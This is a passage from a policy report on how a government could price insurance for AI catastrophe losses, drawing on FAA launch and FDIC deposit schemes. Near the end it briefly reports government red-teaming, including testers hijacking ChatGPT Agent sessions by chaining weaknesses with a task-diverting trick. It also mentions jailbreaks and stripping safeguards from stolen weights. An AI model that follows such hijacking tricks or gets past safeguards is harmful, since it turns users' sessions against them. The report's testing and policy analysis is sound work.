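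√((log 10)² + (log 10)² + (log 3)²) = √(1 + 1 + 0.23) = 1.49

Since 10 to the power of 1.49 is about 31, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of about 31 in either direction. The table shows how much it would help to have better evidence on one link. Its figures use the $15 million as the middle estimate and rest on the simplifying assumption that the payout is proportional to the damage.

| Evidence | Combined uncertainty | Range of the expected loss |
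|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 31-fold | $0.5 million to $466 million |
| Tests narrow the chance of success to 1.5-fold | 27-fold | $0.6 million to $399 million |
| Tests measure the chance of success perfectly | 26-fold | $0.6 million to $389 million |
| Better data narrows attempts or damage to threefold | 16-fold | $0.9 million to $241 million |

Even a perfect test would barely narrow the range, because most of it comes from the two larger errors. Modestly better data on attempts or damage would narrow it far more. The errors may also be related, since an expert who overestimates how many criminals will try may overestimate the damage too. If all three errors were in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 300.

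*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so knowing any one of them would not be enough to determine the total. The nine experts consulted for the paper disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Part of that difference arises because a probability cannot exceed one, but the quantities are also the factors about which tests provide the least information.

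Better tests can still lower the premium. When an estimate is uncertain by a large factor, the average of the possible values is well above the middle one, because the highest values pull it up. If the 31-fold range covers 95% of the possibilities and the errors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve measured in multiples), the average is about 4.7 times the middle estimate, or $70 million a year. Narrowing the range to 27-fold lowers the average to about $61 million. A developer that gave testers enough access to narrow the range that much would save about $9 million a year without becoming any safer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward deeper access with lower premiums, and this saving is one reason that would make financial sense.

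### Comparing developers

An assessor may not need the full chain to say that one developer is riskier than another. Insurers often set a base rate and multiply it by a rate relativity, which expresses how much more or less a particular customer should pay. If two developers, A and B, face the same attackers and could cause the same damage under the same laws, those links appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel:

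B's relativity to A = B's chance of success ÷ A's chance of success

Suppose the chances are 1 in 10,000 for A's model and 3 in 10,000 for B's. B should then pay three times as much as A, whether A's fair premium is $1.5 million or $150 million.

The same improvement in testing that hardly affected the price level makes a large difference here. If the assessor knows each chance of success only to within a factor of 3, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of 4.7, and B could be anywhere from safer than A to 14 times as risky. If each estimate is narrowed to within a factor of 1.5, the uncertainty in the ratio falls to a factor of 1.8. B is then between 1.7 and 5.3 times as risky as A, and the assessor can defend charging more for B.

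Murray and colleagues also trust comparisons more than absolute figures. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help people rank risks. However, they compared kinds of attack and links in the chain, and did not try to rank developers.

The level of premiums still matters because it determines how much a developer gains from becoming safer. Suppose B's premium is three times A's, a relativity of three, and B could match A's safeguards by spending $20 million a year. If A pays $1.5 million and B pays $4.5 million, B would save only $3 million and has no financial reason to act. If they pay $150 million and $450 million, B would save $300 million.

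A government could avoid estimating the level by choosing the total it wants to collect and dividing that among developers. If five developers have relativities of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, a total of $100 million comes to $10 million a point, so the two safest pay $10 million each and the two riskiest pay $30 million each. Each developer then has a reason to become safer than its rivals. But if all five halved their risk, none would pay less, and the $100 million might bear no relation to what the government eventually has to pay.

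### Scale, security and shared failures

The cancellation works only for links that are the same for every developer, as the damage from a given blackout and liability law probably are. Other links depend on who uses a developer's models, how well the developer guards them, and what else fails at the same time.

Scale is the easiest difference to correct for. If A's model has ten times as many users as B's, and attempts at misuse rise in proportion, A's expected loss is more than three times B's, even though B's model is easier to misuse. Trout and colleagues recommend measuring exposure by actual use, such as the number of requests or tokens a model processes, because revenue and company size are too crude. Developers already have records of this use and could supply them to the assessor.

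Attackers also choose their tools, which is harder to correct for. If B's model is three times as easy to misuse as A's, many attackers will presumably prefer it, so B also faces more attempts and should pay more than three times A's premium. When B later improves its safeguards, some of those attackers may move to A's model, which would raise A's risk even though the model hadn't changed.

Security can reverse a ranking based on safeguards, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its protections. Suppose A has a 10% chance each year of having its weights stolen, and the stolen model would succeed in 20 of 10,000 attempts. A's average chance of success is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 in 10,000, almost the same as B's 3 in 10,000 if B's security is perfect. If premiums were based only on safeguard tests, B would pay three times as much as A for almost the same risk.

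Shared failures make it hard to say which developer caused a payout. Suppose a government reinsurance layer covers the industry's combined losses above $20 billion, and the same jailbreak defeats two developers' safeguards, leaving each owing $15 billion. Neither loss would reach the layer alone, but together they cost the government $10 billion. Since removing either developer's loss would have avoided the whole payout, each developer appears responsible for all of it.

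One solution is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. A developer that joins first adds nothing, and one that joins second adds $10 billion, so each is charged for $5 billion. Murray and colleagues use the same method to divide an increase in risk among the links of their models. The institutes could help by testing whether an attack that works on one developer's model also works on the others.

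The institutes' tests are therefore better suited to setting relativities than price levels, but a fair relativity would need at least three parts: use, safeguards and security. Of these, AISI regularly measures only safeguards. The developer would have to supply records of use and allow inspection of its security.

### Risk models built on test scores

Recent research tries to connect test scores to every link, including those a test does not measure directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. Modellers choose a set of scenarios, break each one into links, and estimate what each link would be without AI. They then pick benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) relevant to each link, ask experts how a given score would change that link, and simulate the result many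 times to get a range for annual damage.

The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop a certain kind of malware, given the hardest task that the model can reliably do. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. After a group discussion, they estimate again. The modellers can then estimate the risk from a new model by looking up its score. This gives the institutes' tests a larger role than the chain above suggests, because a score can also influence the estimates of attackers and damage, although that influence comes entirely from expert judgement.

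The method Murray and colleagues used is demanding. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to consider up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and the process takes weeks or months. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five imaginary experts.

On the scenario that both human experts and the language model estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's. No one knows which was closer to the truth. In the risk models, the AI of October 2025 increased expected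 damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the language model had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones.

Experts can at least catch some errors. To check their method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and the larger group was less consistent. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, which would mean AI had made the attackers weaker. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

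An insurer would have to adapt these risk models. They estimate worldwide damage from one kind of attack, so the insurer would have to divide that damage among developers. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because safeguards were easy to get past when the risk models were built. For an insurer, this leaves out the main thing a developer controls, which is its safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a step for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and AISI's safeguard tests could help estimate it.

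A deeper problem is that the method may not work for extreme losses, which are the main concern for a government that pays only above $20 billion. The experts estimated average damage and how unsure they were of it, but Murray and colleagues doubt that people can judge rare catastrophes this way and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The method also offers no further estimates once a model can do the hardest task on the benchmark, which has already happened with AISI's longest cyber tasks.

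Biology may suit this approach better in one respect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe work by Righetti and Halstead that starts from the result of a test on people, for instance that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this increases the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. AISI already runs tests of this kind, although estimating epidemic risk from a laboratory result still requires judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that researchers have barely studied when expert estimates are suitable for frontier AI, or where they fail.

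### Asking experts for the odds

When an expert survey sets a fee, some respondents can gain by lying, so Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

For example, survey respondents judge whether the annual chance of a certain disaster is above 0.1%. On average, they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. A yes scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about +0.47, and a no scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22.

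This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who thinks the danger is high expects more people to agree than a doubter would, and so expects the group to underestimate how common that view is. They therefore expect an honest answer to pay best, provided they believe most other people are answering honestly too.

Developers pay the fee, so they have a reason to understate the risk. How much a developer gains by doing so depends on how much its answer counts. If the fee follows the average of 100 answers and a developer reports zero when it believes the chance is 1%, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points. With a $15 billion payout, that lowers its own expected-loss charge by $1.5 million a year. Trout suggests either making the reward for honesty large enough to outweigh such gains or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating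 its own fee. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and make sure most respondents are independent experts.

Each defence has a drawback. If a developer's answer is ignored in setting its own fee, the developer can still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating. Making independent experts a large majority of the survey reduces the weight of each developer's answer, but it also reduces the weight of what developers know and outsiders do not, which is Trout's reason for including developers.

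The wording of the survey questions also matters. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a certain amount of computing power. If fees were based on the answers, careful and careless developers would pay the same for models trained with the same amount of computing power. To avoid this, the survey would have to include descriptions of each developer's safeguards and test results, which the institutes are well placed to write.

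The method cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share, because it scores each answer against other answers, not against events. A panel that had overlooked a danger would honestly report that the risk was low. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. In a later call for research collaborators, Trout says forecasting losses is the critical challenge in designing a good backstop, and hopes to adapt prediction markets or similar surveys for this.

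### Asking insurers for the damage

Insurers are better placed than AI experts to estimate damage, since they know what they have covered and what it would cost to replace. The US terrorism programme already collects such estimates through an annual "data call", in which the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers calculate what they would owe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

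In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The office gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Insurers then estimate the total loss, how much would fall within their own deductibles, and how much the government would pay. In one past scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

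Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. Carpenter and colleagues put the terrorism programme's spending at $4 million to $7 million a year, which is less than CAISI's annual appropriation. They also cite an estimate that more than 700 insurers participated in 2017. By comparison, Lloyd's, the insurance market, drew on 57 underwriting firms for its scenarios in 2023. Wide participation matters for AI because one insurer cannot see how many of its competitors' customers rely on the same model.

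An AI data call would therefore improve the estimates of damage and of the share that reaches the government's layer. In the earlier arithmetic, narrowing the uncertainty in the damage estimate from tenfold to threefold improved the price estimate much more than a perfect test of the model did. But the terrorism data call covers only the cost of an attack, and setting a premium also requires the probability of one.

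*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The paper models total losses as a random number of events, each with a random cost. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the sum of each scenario's yearly rate multiplied by its average payout. For example, three scenarios with assumed rates of 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02% and payouts of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion would give $5 million + $6 million + $6 million, or $17 million.

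That total leaves out anything the writers failed to imagine. A fourth scenario with a rate of 0.05% and a payout of $30 billion would add $15 million and nearly double the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Repeating the exercise gradually moves events out of the last group, but no one can know how many remain.

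AISI and CAISI could write the scenarios, since they see how models fail in tests. This would keep the scenario writers independent of the underwriters, which *Dark Speculation* describes as valuable, and leave the insurance calculations to firms that already employ people to make them.

The exercise would be harder for AI than for terrorism. An AI catastrophe could cross borders or set off others, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, while the terrorism scenarios describe particular events in particular places. Insurers are also adding AI exclusions to their policies. If the data call covered only what they would owe, they could truthfully report owing nothing for a disaster that ruined thousands of customers, so an AI version would also have to collect losses before exclusions are applied. Underwriters have no special knowledge of how likely an AI is to escape control, so their probabilities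 may be little better than guesses.

### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues suggest a more direct use of test results. They call evaluation scores "quasi-actuarial data", because a set of simulated tasks produces a failure rate much as a claims record does. Leaving out the insurer's profit, their formula for a business that uses AI agents is

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared-risk loading

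Ordinary evaluations estimate the probability of failure per unit of use. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, shows how severe a failure could be. Exposure is the amount of use. The last three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry it is used in, and the chance that many customers will claim at once.

This works well for small, frequent losses. If a customer-service agent wrongly issues a refund in 5 of 1,000 simulated conversations, handles 100,000 real ones a year, and loses $200 each time, the expected annual loss is 0.005 × 100,000 × $200, or $100,000. The insurer can use the result immediately and correct it as claims arrive. It can also charge two businesses that use the same model different premiums if one has better safeguards.

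The backstop's losses are too rare for this approach. No simulation runs often enough to count disasters that happen once in several million attempts, and no claims will arrive to correct a mistaken rate. Trout and colleagues also call the shared-risk loading the most uncertain term in their formula. They consider that risk low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most AI systems in use do narrow jobs and a single failure is unlikely to spread to many customers. But they expect it to grow quickly. A public backstop would exist largely to cover the shared losses that private insurers exclude.

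Their figures from older kinds of insurance suggest that an assessor would not need to make very fine distinctions. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. A 40% discount means the worst-rated customer pays about 1.7 times as much as the best-rated one, so the threefold gap between A and B would be unusually large. But a relativity that is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 cannot reliably support a 1.7-fold difference in price, so the assessor would have to give most developers the same rating until its evidence improved.

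### A flat price with conditions

A government could require every developer to meet the same safety standard instead of trying to price each developer's risk. Trout lists this option, mandatory security measures without risk pricing, among the alternatives that a study of backstops should compare, along with risk pricing without mandatory measures. Each developer would pay a flat fee, or one that rose with the use of its models, and would lose its cover if it fell below the standard.

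This requires less of the institutes. They would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards withstand a set amount of expert attack, which is close to what AISI already does, but they would not have to put a dollar value on the result. Conditions also work when premiums are too small to influence developers. In the earlier example, a $3 million saving would not persuade B to spend $20 million on safeguards, but the threat of losing its cover might.

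Some regulators set a condition as a maximum risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flying hours. AISI could not verify such a limit for an AI model, so an AI scheme would have to require particular measures, such as a level of protection for model weights or a minimum time for experts to break the safeguards. If a measure did not work on more capable models, every developer could meet the standard and still have dangerous models.

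A uniform standard also gives a developer no reason to exceed it, and a flat fee makes safer developers subsidise riskier ones. The five developers in the earlier disclosure example had fair premiums between $6.5 million and $32.5 million, averaging $19.5 million. At a flat $19.5 million, the safest developer would pay three times its fair premium. If the scheme were voluntary, that developer might leave, which would raise the average for the rest. A flat fee therefore works best when membership is compulsory.

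Even with a flat price, whoever decides how strict the standard should be is judging the size of the risk, whether or not anyone writes down a number. A rule that costs five developers $20 million each and halves the expected loss pays for itself only if that loss was above $200 million a year. The loss should include damage below the layer, damage above it, and damage that victims cannot recover in court, as well as the government's payout.

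The two approaches can be combined, since Trout treats risk-based premiums and conditions of cover as separate tools. Given what the institutes can measure now, a government could make cover depend on minimum standards, charge a base fee for each unit of use, and add a surcharge only where tests show a clear difference between developers. With a base fee of $20 million and a surcharge of 50%, a developer with plainly weaker safeguards would pay $30 million. The extra $10 million is less than the $20 million B's improvements would cost, so most safety improvements would still have to come from the minimum standard.

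## Public insurers that already rely on a government technical assessor

The US government already runs two schemes in which officials' technical judgement sets the terms of insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates how much insurance a rocket company must hold for a launch, and bank examiners' ratings help determine what each bank pays for deposit insurance. The launch scheme is good evidence that an assessor can start work before there are claims to learn from. But both schemes depend on legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, and both require either physical models or a long record of failures.

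### The maximum probable loss of a rocket launch

Since 1988 the US government has shared liability for commercial rocket launch accidents with the launch companies. A company insures itself against harm to third parties, broadly people and businesses with no part in the launch, up to an amount called the maximum probable loss. If claims exceed that amount, the government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since January 1989. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, put this limit at about $3.1 billion for 2017.

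The maximum probable loss is the greatest loss that the FAA thinks a launch could reasonably be expected to cause. Under the rules in force in August 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, a loss to third parties counts if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. The threshold for government property and personnel is 1 in 100,000. The FAA cannot require more than $500 million of insurance for third parties or $100 million for government property, and it must require less if the world market does not sell that much at a reasonable cost. The new proposals that AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* described in November concern aborted flights and re-entry, and would not change these thresholds.

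The FAA outlined its calculation to an industry committee in 2023, and the committee published the outline in *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), its report to the FAA. The main steps are:

1. List every feasible accident, with its probability and the places where debris could land.
2. Find out how many people and buildings are in those places.
3. Use physical models to predict casualties and damage, with separate models for people outdoors and people inside buildings.
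4. Count $3 million for each casualty, meaning a death or serious injury, and add the property damage.
5. Simulate a large number of accidents and find the loss whose probability matches the threshold.

The table applies the last two steps to a hypothetical launch. It uses GAO's simpler description of the method, in which property damage adds 25% to the cost of casualties.

| Chance of at least this many casualties | Casualties | Loss |
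|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | $7.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 12 | $45 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 40 | $150 million |

The operator must buy $45 million of insurance. The $150 million accident is possible, but its probability is below the threshold, so the government would be liable for the other $105 million. Real requirements have been similar. Five licences active in 2016 had an average maximum probable loss of $51 million, ranging from $10 million to $99 million. By the same arithmetic, that is about 14 casualties on average, ranging from 3 to 26.

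The government's expected loss is tiny if the FAA's estimates are right. Claims would exceed the insurance less than once in 10 million launches, so even if each such case led to a full $3.1 billion payout, the average loss would be less than $310 a launch. At the 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year that the FAA expects by 2035, that comes to about $3 million a year. This helps explain how the scheme can work without charging operators a premium for the federal layer. Forgoing a premium would be harder for an AI backstop with a 1 in 200 chance of a large payout each year.

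The federal promise is also conditional. The president has to submit a compensation plan, and Congress has to approve it and provide the money. The government does not pay a party whose own wilful misconduct caused the harm. The arrangement was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress extended it to September 2028 in a defence bill, SpaceNews reported. Under *51 U.S.C. § 50915*, it applies to licences for which the FAA has a complete application by then.

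The FAA gets the information it needs because nobody may launch without meeting the insurance rules. An operator must supply the data, and the FAA then has 90 days to issue its figure. The operator must report any changes in writing, and the FAA can amend the figure until the launch is complete. An operator that breaks the rules can lose its licence or face a civil penalty.

But the operator's insurer must still pay victims if the operator broke the policy's conditions or failed to pay the premium, so punishing the operator doesn't leave its victims unpaid. An AI backstop could apply the same rule when a developer refuses a test.

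### What auditors found wrong with the launch method

The FAA's launch office chose the threshold of 1 in 10 million because it believed Congress wanted launch operators to buy some insurance, not because of loss data. When it proposed its rules in 1996, the office thought the chance of a launch from a federal site injuring a third party was no more than about 1 in 1 million. A threshold at that level would have produced a maximum probable loss of zero, and operators would not have needed insurance.

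GAO has criticised the calculation since 2012, when it questioned whether the method was sound and found that the FAA had not updated crucial parts of it since 1988. The FAA replied that its approach was conservative. According to GAO's second *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* report, published in 2017, the FAA's own contractors had found that the method probably overestimated the number of casualties, and that it overestimated property damage in some cases and underestimated it in others. The figure of $3 million for each casualty was probably too low, because the FAA had not changed it since 1988.

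The FAA began using simulations to estimate casualties in 2016 and cut the allowance for property damage from 50% to 25%. Both changes tended to reduce the insurance that operators had to buy. The FAA did not update the $3 million figure. If it had risen with inflation, as the federal limit did, it would have been about $6.2 million by 2017, and the average insurance requirement would have been roughly $105 million instead of $51 million. The government has therefore taken on more of the risk without anyone deciding that it should.

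In its 2018 report, GAO also found that the FAA had not reconsidered its probability thresholds after changing the method. The FAA had not worked out what the new method would cost operators in premiums or the government in liability, and it had consulted the industry only to a limited extent. FAA officials blamed a lack of staff and data. In January 2025 the agency was still deciding whether to change the $3 million figure. GAO's tracker still lists three of the report's four recommendations as open. The FAA completed the fourth in May 2026, when it chose one simulation tool as its preferred method for every launch.

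The industry committee that reported in 2024 recommended changes that would mostly reduce operators' costs. It proposed a threshold of 1 in 1 million, which would cut the requirement in the invented example from $45 million to $7.5 million. It also wanted to keep the $3 million figure, though it cited an average settlement of $5.2 million per death after small-aircraft accidents. Most of the committee's 29 voting members represented launch companies, spaceports, insurers or trade bodies. Twenty-six members endorsed the report as written, and none opposed it.

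The committee supported its case by noting that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 had injured no one outside the launch operation. At 95% confidence, that record only rules out an injury rate above about 3 in 1,000 launches, which is 30,000 times the FAA's threshold, so it cannot show whether 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 million is right for any particular loss.

The committee's complaint about secrecy is stronger. The FAA refused it full access to reports on a contractor's simulation tool and gave no reasons, so operators could not check how the tool produced their figures. The committee asked for a published guide to the method, a breakdown of the factors behind each result, and an independent review. An AI assessor would have better reasons to keep some tests secret, such as those on biological weapons, but developers would make the same complaint if those tests raised their costs.

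### How examiners' ratings affect a bank's premium

The launch scheme sets the amount of insurance but leaves its price to private insurers, whereas in deposit insurance the public insurer sets the price. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, normally up to $250,000 each, and charges banks premiums in advance. Government examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months and have the legal right to read their loan files and question their managers.

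The examiners rate each bank on six components, known by their initials as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. Each rating runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The bank also gets an overall rating, which reflects the examiners' judgement and need not equal the average of the six.

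For an established bank with less than $10 billion in assets, the overall rating sets a minimum and a maximum premium rate. A formula then determines the rate within that range, using the six ratings and financial measures such as capital, profits and bad loans. The table gives the rates that took effect in January 2023, before certain adjustments. They apply to the bank's assessment base, which is roughly its assets minus its equity.

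| Overall rating | Annual rate | Annual premium on a $1 billion base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.05% to 0.18% | $0.5 million to $1.8 million |
| 3 | 0.08% to 0.32% | $0.8 million to $3.2 million |
| 4 or 5 | 0.18% to 0.32% | $1.8 million to $3.2 million |

Larger banks get a score instead. The FDIC takes a weighted average of the six ratings, *C*, and converts it into points:

Points = 25 + (20 ÷ 3) × (*C*² − 1)

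A bank with a 2 in every category gets 45 points, and one with a 3 in every category gets about 78. These points make up 30% of the performance score. The rest comes from measures of how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets and a withdrawal of its funding. The FDIC then adjusts the result for how much it would lose if the bank failed, and may move the total by up to 15 points using its own judgement.

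Suppose a large bank's other measures contribute 35 points and the adjustments change nothing. If its ratings all worsen from 2 to 3, its score rises from 48.5 to 58.5. Under the 2023 schedule, its rate would rise from about 0.083% to 0.117%, because the rate increases with the cube of the score. On a $100 billion base, the annual premium would rise about 40%, from about $83 million to $117 million. That is much less than the threefold gap between developers A and B in the earlier example.

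The FDIC calibrated the small-bank formula with a statistical model that predicts which banks will fail within three years. The data included more than a thousand failures from the 1980s onwards, so the FDIC could measure how much more often banks failed if they had poor ratings or little capital. Few large banks have failed, so the large-bank score relies more on expert judgement about how such banks performed in the 2008 financial crisis. The five or so frontier developers are in a similar position to the large banks, except that none has yet been through a comparable crisis.

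Banks are not allowed to publish their ratings, because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the bank to fail. Ratings of AI developers would also need to be confidential, because a public report of weak safeguards would show attackers which model to use.

A bank that disputes its premium can ask the FDIC for a review within 90 days. To contest the rating itself, the bank appeals separately to the agency whose examiners gave the rating. For many banks, that is another agency, such as the Federal Reserve, whose ratings the FDIC uses when it sets premiums.

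### Whether ratings and premiums anticipated failures

Examiners' ratings help predict bank failure, but they go out of date quickly. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared them with a statistical model based on banks' regular financial reports. Once a rating was more than about six months old, the model was usually better at predicting whether the bank would survive. An AI assessor's ratings would go out of date sooner, since a generation of frontier models may last only four months.

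Premiums have sometimes failed to reflect even the risks that examiners could see. From 1996 to 2006, the law prevented the FDIC from charging most well-rated banks while its fund was above a target, so more than 90% of banks paid nothing. Because the fund had collected premiums from few banks in good years, the ratings did little to protect it when almost 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013. The fund was about $21 billion in deficit by the end of 2009, and the FDIC had to collect extra money from the surviving banks during the crisis.

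In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, 31 supervisory findings were still unresolved. Examiners rated Signature satisfactory overall until just before it closed.

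Better premiums alone would not have covered the losses. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets. Even at the highest rate in the table, 0.32%, a bank with a $200 billion base would pay $640 million a year. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its fund about $20 billion, or about 31 years of those premiums. It later recovered about $16 billion through a special charge based on banks' uninsured deposits, regardless of their ratings. Charging the survivors would be much harder in a backstop with only a handful of members.

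The failures also show the limits of inspection. Supervisors had legal access to Silicon Valley Bank's records and found many of its weaknesses, but they did not act on them forcefully enough. Even if AISI gained access to every model and reported a serious weakness, a backstop would still need someone willing to suspend cover or require a repair before the next release.

### What AISI and CAISI would need

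The table compares the conditions that made the two schemes workable with the institutes' present position.

| Condition | Space launch | Deposit insurance | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to get information | No launch without it | Legal right to inspect | Voluntary agreements |
| Basis for estimates | Physical models of accidents | Many past failures | Tests of models, but few data on attackers or damage |
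| Defined event | Injury or property damage from a licensed launch | A regulator closes a bank | None |
| Way to challenge a result | FAA can amend its figure when it gets new information | Review of the premium and appeal of the rating | No insurance decision to appeal |

Legislation could supply three of the four by giving the assessor a right to test models, defining which AI losses trigger payment, and creating an appeal body. A right to test would be more useful to CAISI than to AISI, because most of the developers concerned are American.

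The basis for estimates is harder to create for AI. Falling debris follows known laws of physics, but criminals choose their targets, and AISI has no equivalent of the FAA's population maps to show how many companies are exposed to them. Nor can it yet base estimates on past failures, as is done in banking.

A launch is also a much smaller thing to assess than an AI model. It has a known route, and for an orbital flight the required insurance usually ends about 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. A model may run for months in thousands of businesses, so a backstop would need rules for when cover starts and ends. The backstop could cover one version of a model for a fixed period and treat any major change as a new launch, much as the FAA requires operators to report changes.

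The FAA's workload suggests that the earlier staffing estimate is plausible. The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) reports that six changes to one licence took 10,747 hours of staff time, while 13 changes to another took 6,846. At 40 hours a week, that is about 45 staff-weeks per change for the first licence and 13 for the second. The earlier estimate assumed 40 staff-weeks for each AI evaluation. The FAA's hours cover all the work on a licence change, and insurance is only part of that work.

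The FAA's launch scheme weakens the argument that AI insurance must wait for claims. CSIS would have Congress collect loss data before setting the size of a backstop's layers, but the FAA has set insurance requirements for more than 30 years with almost no third-party losses to learn from. GAO found in 2012 that no claim had ever exceeded an operator's insurance. A government could likewise use test results and simulated disasters to decide how much insurance an AI developer must hold, then adjust the figure as evidence arrives.

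But the FAA has only had to decide where private insurance ends and federal payment begins. It has never had to defend a price for the federal layer, and with no claims, nobody knows how accurate its figures are. No large loss exposed the outdated $3 million figure, and only contractors and auditors questioned it. An AI scheme that started without claims would therefore need regular outside audits, with deadlines for the assessor to respond.

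Copying the launch rules exactly could also set the retention too low, because they limit the required insurance to what the market sells at a reasonable cost. If developers could buy only today's specialist AI policies, the retention would be $50 million or less, however dangerous the model, and public money would cover losses above it. The launch rules let a company prove in other ways that it can pay, so an AI scheme could set the retention higher and require a developer to cover the difference from its own funds.

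## Working with developers and answering to government

AISI and CAISI help developers find and fix flaws in their models, which is a different job from deciding what each developer should pay for cover. They also answer to politicians who want AI companies to invest and grow. AISI often publishes results unfavourable to developers, and there is no public evidence that it has softened any, but none of its findings has yet raised a developer's premium. CAISI is in a weaker position because in 2026 the White House reportedly forced out one of its heads and told it to stop publishing its assessments.

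### Finding flaws for developers to fix

The institute usually begins its work before a model's release. It attacks the model's safeguards and privately tells the developer which attacks succeeded. The developer repairs the weakness and describes the work in a system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In the 2026 cards that Transformer compared, developers credit AISI with several finds and CAISI with none.

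CAISI has done similar work before. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined these weaknesses with a trick that diverts an agent from its task, and could then take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

The developer gets free expert help and can tell customers that a government institute has tested its model. The developer also writes the card, so it decides which of the institute's findings the public reads about, and so an insurer would need the results directly from the institute.

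Ministers describe AISI's relationship with developers as a partnership. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle said AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. The Cabinet Office still called developers "industry partners" in September 2026, when reporters asked about the model that Anthropic had not supplied, according to LBC. If AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, the developer decides. The Commons business committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, the Society for Computers and Law reports. Under a backstop, the assessor's judgment would sometimes have to prevail over the developer's.

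### Shared staff, research and money

Many of AISI's technical staff used to work for the companies whose models they test. Mint lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their former employers. Few other people know how to test a frontier model. But a tester may be assessing former colleagues' work, and may want to return to the industry later.

The best evidence on whether such ties soften ratings comes from American banking. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many banks, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient. The study found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. It linked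 the difference partly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy.

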